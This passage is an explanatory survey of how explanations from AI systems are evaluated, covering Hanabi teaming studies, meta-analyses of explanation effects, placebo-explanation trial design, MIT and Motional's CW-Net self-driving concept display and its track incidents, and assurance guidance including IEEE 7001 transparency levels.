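The experiment also used no model. The researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations themselves, including explanations that supported the wrong suggestions. This let them control quality, but there was no model reasoning for the explanations to be faithful or unfaithful to. The experiment tests how people respond to different formats.

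### Two partners at cards

In some jobs, people have to coordinate with a system from moment to moment and have no time to read an explanation. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they can exchange only a limited number of hints, so they have to work out why their partner gave each one.

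In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games of Hanabi with each of two artificial partners, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play was trained with a reinforcement learning method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. Experienced players rated Other-Play especially low, while novices rated the two about equally. One experienced player scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and only 28 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another complained that Other-Play ignored the information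 in the hints.

Judged by team score, the two partners would be about equally interpretable, but the players clearly disagreed. The players may have been wrong. Siu, Peña and colleagues asked them whether they understood each partner but never tested whether they could predict its next card. The scores are also noisy because each game used different cards, so the lack of a significant difference among 29 people doesn't show that the partners were equally good.

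*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) repeated the comparison with 241 people and a wider choice of partners. This time, people preferred some of the learned partners to the rule-based ones, so the earlier result does not apply to learned partners in general.

### The average effect of an explanation

A single experiment with a few dozen people per group can't settle whether explanations help, so researchers pool results from several experiments. They usually express each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means a gap of 5 percentage points.

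Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies in which people had to choose the right category for each case. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The size of the effect depends almost entirely on the comparison:

| Comparison | Source | Effect | 95% interval |
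|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI without them | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person with AI, against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Person with AI, against the better of person and AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

A company could truthfully report that an AI that explains its answers improves people's work by half a standard deviation, but most of that improvement comes from the answers themselves. The explanations add about 1 percentage point, under the same assumption about the spread of scores.

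It is doubtful whether adding explanations improves task performance. When Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, the effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the average was 0.07, and the interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag left out experiments that asked people to predict the model's output, so these figures don't measure whether explanations help with prediction.

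Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from working with AI in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This gain is measured against people working alone, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and don't claim that the explanations caused the larger gain. They also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and likewise found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

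Explanations can help in one task and do nothing in another, even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations hardly helped. The paper's analysis suggests that this was because the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. For example, highlighting the word "gorgeous" adds little because readers already know it is a compliment.

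Explanations may have more room to improve decisions in medicine. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people made correct decisions about radiology reports more often when they had explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and four reported no change. These counts may not reflect the effect of explanations alone, because many of the studies compared doctors before and after they received help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when doctors received both an AI's diagnosis and a heat map, but the diagnosis alone might have raised it as much. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) separated the effects of predictions and explanations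 by giving one group no AI, another the AI's predictions, and a third the predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding explanations brought no particular further improvement.

### Agreement that doesn't depend on being right

An explanation can raise people's scores simply by making them agree with the system more often. If it makes every answer more convincing, right or wrong, it can also encourage people to accept wrong answers, which researchers call over-reliance.

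Suppose the hospital robot asks staff to confirm each stop, and it is right to stop in 80 cases out of 100. Staff either agree or send it on its way:

| | Agree when it is right | Agree when it is wrong | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| Convincing explanation | 90% | 90% | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 78 |

The convincing explanation adds 12 correct decisions, but staff still can't tell a good stop from a bad one. They miss 18 of the 20 mistakes, up from 14. If the robot were right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42. Staff agree with the robot less often when given the informative explanation than when given the convincing one, but only the informative explanation helps them tell good stops from bad ones. Researchers therefore have to report results separately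 for the cases in which the system is wrong, as with invalid specifications.

People can also rely on a system too little. In the apartment experiments, they deviated from the model's predictions when these were accurate and followed them too closely when they were badly wrong. Explanations don't always increase agreement. In the experiment by Silva and colleagues, people accepted the robot's advice about equally often in all eight groups, whether the advice was good or bad. Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model, in experiments on loan approval and on screening job candidates. In both, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor.

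People may need to find out when the system is wrong before they can use its explanations well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, comparing people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The effect was −0.31 when people got explanations but never learned the right answers, and +0.30 when they also learned the right answers.

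This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive estimate comes from 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. Silva and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every question and still found no benefit from explanations. However, they also told participants that a different robot was advising them each time, so participants could not have learned how much to trust any one robot.

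### Why a trial needs an empty explanation

Comparing people with and without an explanation doesn't show why the explanation helped. Its content may have helped, or seeing any message on the screen may have made people slow down, look again or feel that they should agree. Drug trials address the same problem by giving one group a placebo.

The hospital could do likewise with three groups of staff, all of whom see the robot's decision. One group gets no explanation. Another gets the real one, such as "Stopped: bright reflection on floor, weak echo." The last gets a message of the same length and style that fits any stop, such as "Stopped: sensor readings met the safety criteria." Say the groups handle 80%, 86% and 85% of stops correctly:

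- real explanation against none: 86 − 80 = 6 points
- empty explanation against none: 85 − 80 = 5 points
- real explanation against empty: 86 − 85 = 1 point

If the hospital compared only the first two groups, it would credit the explanation with all 6 points. Adding the third group shows that it can attribute only one of those points to the explanation's information about the robot. The other five are still useful, but they are not evidence of understanding, because the hospital could get them from an uninformative message.

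It is hard to write a truly empty explanation. A heat map taken from another image, for example, would direct people to the wrong place. If the group given that map scored 78%, the real explanation would seem to be worth 8 points, which is more than its advantage over no explanation. Experiments include a group without explanations partly to detect this error.

Detecting the one-point difference also requires a large trial. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial needs about 45 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, and about 1,600 per group for a 1-point difference. By the same calculation, detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 would take about 1,900 per group. Silva and colleagues had many groups, but none received an empty explanation and none was nearly that large.

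### What a better score leaves open

A well-run trial can show that an explanation helps particular people do a particular job. For example, if nurses who see a hospital robot's messages clear more of its mistaken stops than nurses who see empty messages, the messages are useful, and the hospital can decide whether to keep them without a theory of understanding.

The nurses might still understand very little. They could have learned that messages mentioning reflections usually accompany mistakes, without learning how the robot detects obstacles or what it would do in a room full of mirrors. A software change could then make their rule useless. Researchers can check for this by adding a prediction test to the same trial, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did.

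An unchanged score is just as hard to interpret. The explanation may have taught people nothing, they may have known it already, or they may have learned something the task gave them no chance to use. The apartment study is an example of the last case. The formula helped its participants little, but the researchers used it to choose their trick apartments. They saw that the model added $350,000 to the price for every bathroom and realised that it would overprice a small apartment with too many of them. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box.

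## Evidence from autonomous vehicles and from assurance practice

Engineers who test self-driving cars also have to find the cases in which a system will go wrong, but they can't read a driving network the way those researchers read the apartment formula. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tried to make part of such a network readable in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), a later version of which appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The team, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, built named concepts into a car's decision process, then tested whether people who saw those concepts could better predict what the car would do.

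### Deciding by way of named concepts

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a planner, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path, based on a neural network. The planner condenses data from cameras and lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) into a summary of the car's surroundings, which it uses to choose a path. The summary consists of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

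The team's Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, goes into the middle of the planner. It turns the summary into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner's final stage, which rates the possible paths, has to use these scores. A dashboard shows the same scores to the person in the driver's seat while the car is moving. The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions.

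Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations "causally faithful" because the concepts on the dashboard help produce the decision. Tomov, who works at Motional and was one of the study's two senior authors, contrasts them with explanations in ordinary sentences, which can be easy to understand but inaccurate (*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, 2026).

This kind of faithfulness guarantees only that a score contributed to the planner's choice. When the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high and the planner brakes, there may still be no stopped vehicle on the road, and the score may also respond to things other than stopped vehicles.

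In the 2024 version of the study, the scores were often a poor guide to the road. Researchers usually grade such a classifier by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

CW-Net's average F1 across the concepts was 0.31. F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that it detects. A classifier would score 0.31 if 31% of its detections were correct and it found 31% of the real cases, or if 90% were correct but it found only 19%. Rare concepts tend to score low because a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. For cyclists, however, the F1 was 0.00, which means CW-Net never correctly detected one.

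Making a planner decide through concepts could also make it drive worse, since the original summary may contain useful information that no concept covers. Kenny and colleagues checked this with nuPlan, a public benchmark that tests planners on recorded traffic, and found a difference in driving performance of less than 1%. This is good evidence that CW-Net does little harm on average. But if adding the concepts doubled a planner's crashes from one to two in every 1,000 simulated drives, and a crash scored zero, the average score would fall by only about 0.1%. As with Rosenfeld's D, a small gap in performance doesn't show that two systems behave alike in the cases that matter most.

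### The cone and the parked vehicles

Motional installed CW-Net in a test car and drove it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. The car used an earlier, experimental planner that Tomov describes as competitive but with notable gaps. Kenny and colleagues describe individual incidents from the track tests and give no participant statistics. The incidents are examples of what an explanation can reveal, but they can't be used to estimate how often one will help.

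In one incident, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The dashboard showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The planner was apparently reacting to the place as if a vehicle had stopped ahead. Tomov attributes this behavior to the planner's training data.

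This incident was a small prediction test. Someone who thought the cone had stopped the car would have expected it to drive on once the cone was gone, while someone who believed the dashboard would have expected it to stop again. CW-Net belongs to roughly the same family as the concept bottleneck models that Lee and colleagues graded "no" for being predictive, but here a concept yielded a new and correct prediction about the car's behaviour.

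Removing the cone showed that the planner would stop without it, but not that the imaginary vehicle was the cause, because the planner could have been responding to something else at the same spot. CW-Net's design allows a more direct test: setting the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero and checking whether the planner then plans to drive on.

The car also stopped repeatedly near parked vehicles. For this incident, Kenny and colleagues used a parallel version of CW-Net, which reads concepts from the planner's internal activity without making the final stage depend on them. This version can't make the car drive worse because it doesn't affect the planner's decisions, but its explanations are less faithful for the same reason. The planner's summary may contain enough information to infer that a parked vehicle is near, even if the final stage doesn't use it. The parked-vehicle incident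 is therefore weaker evidence than the cone incident about why the car stopped, although the dashboard would look the same to the driver.

### A safe stop that hid a fault

The most informative incident involved a cyclist. The car stopped every time it came near the cyclist, so the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the driver noticed that the score for "close to cyclist" stayed low, and became more cautious before anyone knew the full cause.

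Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had braked when the car got too close. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to use information about cyclists.

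An ordinary prediction test would have missed this fault. The driver correctly predicted every time that the car would stop for the cyclist, even though his mental model was wrong. The car's record was also perfect. The two explanations of the stop lead to different predictions only in other situations, such as when the emergency system is switched off or reacts too late. A tester who already suspected the planner could simulate those situations, but the driver had a reason to suspect it because of what the dashboard showed.

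How strong a reason depends on how reliable the display is. Suppose the driver begins 90% sure that the planner responds to cyclists. If it does, "close to cyclist" lights up in 90% of encounters, and if it doesn't, it never lights up. One encounter with no light should reduce the driver's confidence to

0.9 × 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 47%.

If the concept lit up in only 30% of the encounters in which the planner was responding, its absence should lower the driver's confidence only to 86%. If it never lit up, the driver would learn nothing from its absence.

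CW-Net's F1 of 0.00 for cyclists seems to put it in this last category. The driver could not tell from the dashboard whether the planner was failing to account for the cyclist or the classifier was broken, and the later analysis had to determine which. But the same fault probably caused the zero. If the planner received no information about cyclists, its internal summary would have given CW-Net little or nothing to detect. An engineer who compared the scores with recordings of known cyclists might have found the blind spot without putting the car on the track.

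The engineer might also have found it by checking which inputs the planner received, which would have been simpler and wouldn't have required CW-Net. But that check would not have explained the stops near the cone, where the planner had the right kind of information and processed it incorrectly.

The incident also shows a limit of causal faithfulness. The emergency system braked for the cyclist without using CW-Net's concepts, so Tomov's statement that a concept triggered the braking if the car brakes doesn't hold here. CW-Net explains the planner's choice, which the car doesn't always follow. A dashboard meant for passengers would also have to show when another system had taken over. Otherwise, passengers might mistake a faithful account of the planner for an explanation of the stop.

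### The studies with larger groups

The team also ran online studies, which differ between the 2024 version and the one in *Nature*:

| Study | Participants | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 120 | Agreement with the driver's mistaken belief about the car | 3.37 with explanations, 5.46 without |
| *Nature* version, prediction | 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts | Prediction of the car's behaviour | Better with explanations |
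| *Nature* version, situational awareness | 99, after attention checks | Prediction of the car's behaviour, with concepts or with speed and steering information | Better with concepts, including in surprising events |

The standardised difference in the 2024 study was 1.58, much larger than the 0.09 that Haag found for the average effect of explanations on task performance, but the two figures measure different things. Participants in the 2024 study rated how far they agreed with the driver's belief and didn't have to predict anything. A display that reads "approaching stopped vehicle" almost states that the driver is wrong to blame a cone. The result shows that people understood and accepted the display. A false but confidently worded display might have changed their minds just as much.

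The *Nature* studies are better evidence because they tested predictions. Comparing the concepts with speed and steering information was also a good choice, because that information serves partly as a placebo explanation, although a car's speed does help predict what it will do next.

The other study had only nine experts and 30 non-experts, so it provides little evidence about whether the two groups benefit equally. Groups that small would reliably reveal only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. Because experts know the planner, they may need the concepts less or get more out of them.

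The Rundown points out that a person was driving when the team made the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. The concepts on the display were therefore not controlling the car. Better predictions on those recordings show that the concepts help people follow traffic, but are weaker evidence that people understood how the planner makes decisions. The planner was driving in the track incidents, but there were too few of them to measure an average effect.

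The study's internal and external evidence support different claims. CW-Net's design shows that the concepts contribute to the planner's decisions, which no prediction score could establish. The prediction studies show that people can use the concepts. If people had predicted the vehicle's behavior no better with CW-Net, its explanations would still have been causally faithful, but they would not have helped a safety driver.

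Nobody has shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown reports that the team calls it a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the dashboard, and reading them takes their eyes off the road. A trial of whether CW-Net helps safety drivers would have to measure how early they take over when the planner is about to fail, and how often they take over when it isn't.

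### When nobody can test every situation

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, explained why a good driving record wouldn't be enough. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* argues that an autonomous system can face more combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions than anyone could ever test, a problem it calls the state-space explosion. Even 30 yes-or-no facts about a road scene can combine in more than a billion ways, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years.

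Testers often handle a large number of possible cases by testing a sample. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in a million cases, they would need about three million consecutive trials without a failure. That might be possible in simulation, but the trials would have to resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. Three million simulated drives in sunny weather, for example, would provide little evidence of how a car handles snow. Sparrow and colleagues think nobody is likely to know how common different conditions will be in use, even without an enemy who is trying to create unusual ones.

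Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission scores and black-box tests, which cover only inputs and outputs, can't establish that a system makes decisions dependably. Testers also need to see how it perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and selects an action, or they won't know what to repair. When the paper was written, investigators were still working out why an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian earlier that year. The car might have mistaken the pedestrian for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, or expected her to be out of the way in time. It might also have recognised the danger but left the response to the human driver. An outside observer couldn't tell these failures apart, but each would need a different remedy.

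Their distinction between incorrect and incomplete "world models" fits the incidents on Motional's track well. A world model is the information a system holds about its surroundings and itself. It is incorrect if it conflicts with reality, as when the planner reacted to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. It is incomplete if it is accurate but lacks something the system needs, as when the planner had no information about the cyclist. More training examples might correct the first problem, but they would not have solved the second unless somebody had connected the missing input.

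Sparrow and colleagues also want testers to separate faults that an engineer can fix outright from those whose fix involves a trade-off. Connecting the cyclist data looks like a plain improvement. Making the planner slower to infer a stopped vehicle could prevent false stops like the one near the cone, but could also make the car more likely to miss a real vehicle.

The evidence they ask for includes simulations, detailed logs of the system's internal states, and experiments with the people who will operate it. Developers would combine this evidence into an assurance argument, a reasoned case that the system is dependable enough for its purpose. This approach has precedents. The US military fields systems that contain explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody can run enough tests to confirm such figures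 directly.

To find problems efficiently, some researchers concentrate their tests where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. This would help find the point at which a car suddenly brakes, but it could easily miss a blind spot. A planner that doesn't respond to cyclists gives the same output whether or not one is there, so someone has to know that the output should have changed.

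Sparrow and colleagues set out what researchers need to develop, but do not report a trial of the whole approach. The open challenges they list include instruments for observing machine decisions and a theory of decision quality that applies across scenarios. CW-Net is one such instrument, but it covers only one part of one car. Comparing its readings with the correct ones is still difficult, because a system's internal model is usually very different from a person's, and which details matter depends on the task.

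Giving the operator more information isn't always better either. Sparrow and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Barnes in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning agent called RoboLeader. One version of the agent only recommended a new route. A second also gave the reason, such as dense fog, and a third added when that information had arrived. People worked with the agent most efficiently when they used the second version. The third overloaded them, and they relied on the agent too much. An assurance assessor who counted every extra message as a gain in transparency would have rated the third version highest.

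### Evidence for two separate questions

The University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme offers more specific guidance on explanations. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward asks developers to show that an explanation is appropriate and satisfying to its audience and faithful to how the model works. Good results on one point don't make up for missing evidence on the other.

For the people involved, Ward adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's three kinds of evaluation. If software marks fractures in X-rays, for example, radiologists should test the explanations in the product itself. Developers can measure users' mental models, trust, satisfaction or performance, depending on the group. For faithfulness, Ward cites work by Ribeiro and colleagues that tested explanations with simulated users and then with real people. The real people used the explanations to choose which of two models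 would perform better on new data, improve a model by changing its features, and spot irregularities in how a model made decisions.

These tasks test more than whether people like an explanation, but they don't directly measure its faithfulness. A person could pick the better of two models for the wrong reason. Ward also describes the three kinds of evaluation as ways to measure how well explanations convince users, which is a lower standard than understanding.

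CW-Net meets this guidance fairly well. Its design provides evidence of faithfulness, and the prediction studies provide evidence of usefulness. The participants were mainly safety drivers, company experts and members of the public watching recordings, so a developer who wanted to show the display to robotaxi passengers would still need to test it with them during a ride.

Ward recommends weighing faithfulness against ease of understanding, and interpretability against accuracy where those two conflict, but notes Rudin's argument that they need not. The guidance sets no pass marks and gives no method for making these trade-offs. It also reports no test of whether developers who follow it produce explanations that people understand better, or systems with fewer undetected faults. Its advice is based on research into individual evaluation methods.

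### What an assessor can tick off

IEEE 7001 comes closer to setting a pass mark. Winfield and colleagues described the draft standard before IEEE published the final version (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the standard's levels as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent. The standard's checks for stated properties don't measure how well anyone understands the system.

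The draft's level 1 for robot users requires a manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances. Level 2 requires an interactive simulation, and level 3 requires a function that answers "why did you just do that?" At level 4, the robot can also answer "what would you do if…?" The draft leaves level 5 undefined for this group. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scheme with RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear that reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an online visual guide. It would meet those levels even if no parent used the manual or the guide.

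The levels for accident investigators concern what a robot records, and each level adds to the one below. Applied to the cyclist incident, they would have revealed the following:

| Level | What the draft requires | What an investigator could learn about the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surrounding situation | The car approached a cyclist and stopped |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions | The sensors picked up the cyclist and the brakes came on |
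| 3 | High-level decisions as well, in a log that follows an open or industry standard | The planner chose to continue and the emergency system braked |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The planner's choice took no account of the cyclist |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | The same facts, with less effort |

At levels 1 and 2, the stop looks like a success. The fault appears only at level 3, where the log contains the planner's decision as well as the car's movement. This is a good argument for the upper levels and agrees with what Sparrow and colleagues say about diagnosis, but it holds only if the logged reasons are the true ones. A log written afterwards by a separate tool could satisfy a careless assessor at level 4 and mislead the investigator.

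The draft tries to prevent this by defining transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of an action, in a form that means something to the recipient, so false or deceptive information doesn't comply. But applying that rule brings back the problem of faithfulness, because an assessor may be unable to tell whether a robot's answers are true. Whether an answer is true can also depend on which part of the machine it describes. For example, "Because a cyclist was close" correctly explains why Motional's car stopped but misdescribes what its planner was doing.

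A system complies with the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that calling a product "compliant" would be misleading unless its maker gives the level for each group. The appropriate levels depend on the harm the system could do. In another fictional example, a maker of hospital cleaning robots decides against levels 3 and 4 for users, because the robot has only a few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds. That may well be right, but the maker could check by asking hospital staff to predict what the robot will do.

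Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that some of the higher levels required techniques that weren't ready when they wrote, and that explanations can make people overconfident. Their examples show how to apply the levels but don't show whether a higher level leads to better understanding. One later experiment, *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, used the published standard to design a more transparent service robot. The robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and signs in the room. Combining these changes is reasonable for comparing a transparent robot with a less transparent one, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the individual levels.

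In a direct test, researchers would give several groups of people the same robot with different levels of transparency and ask them to predict its behaviour in ordinary and unusual situations. The user levels suit this test because they don't build on one another, so one group could receive only the manual, another only the simulation and another only the "why" function. The researchers could then see whether people at higher levels predicted the robot's behaviour better.
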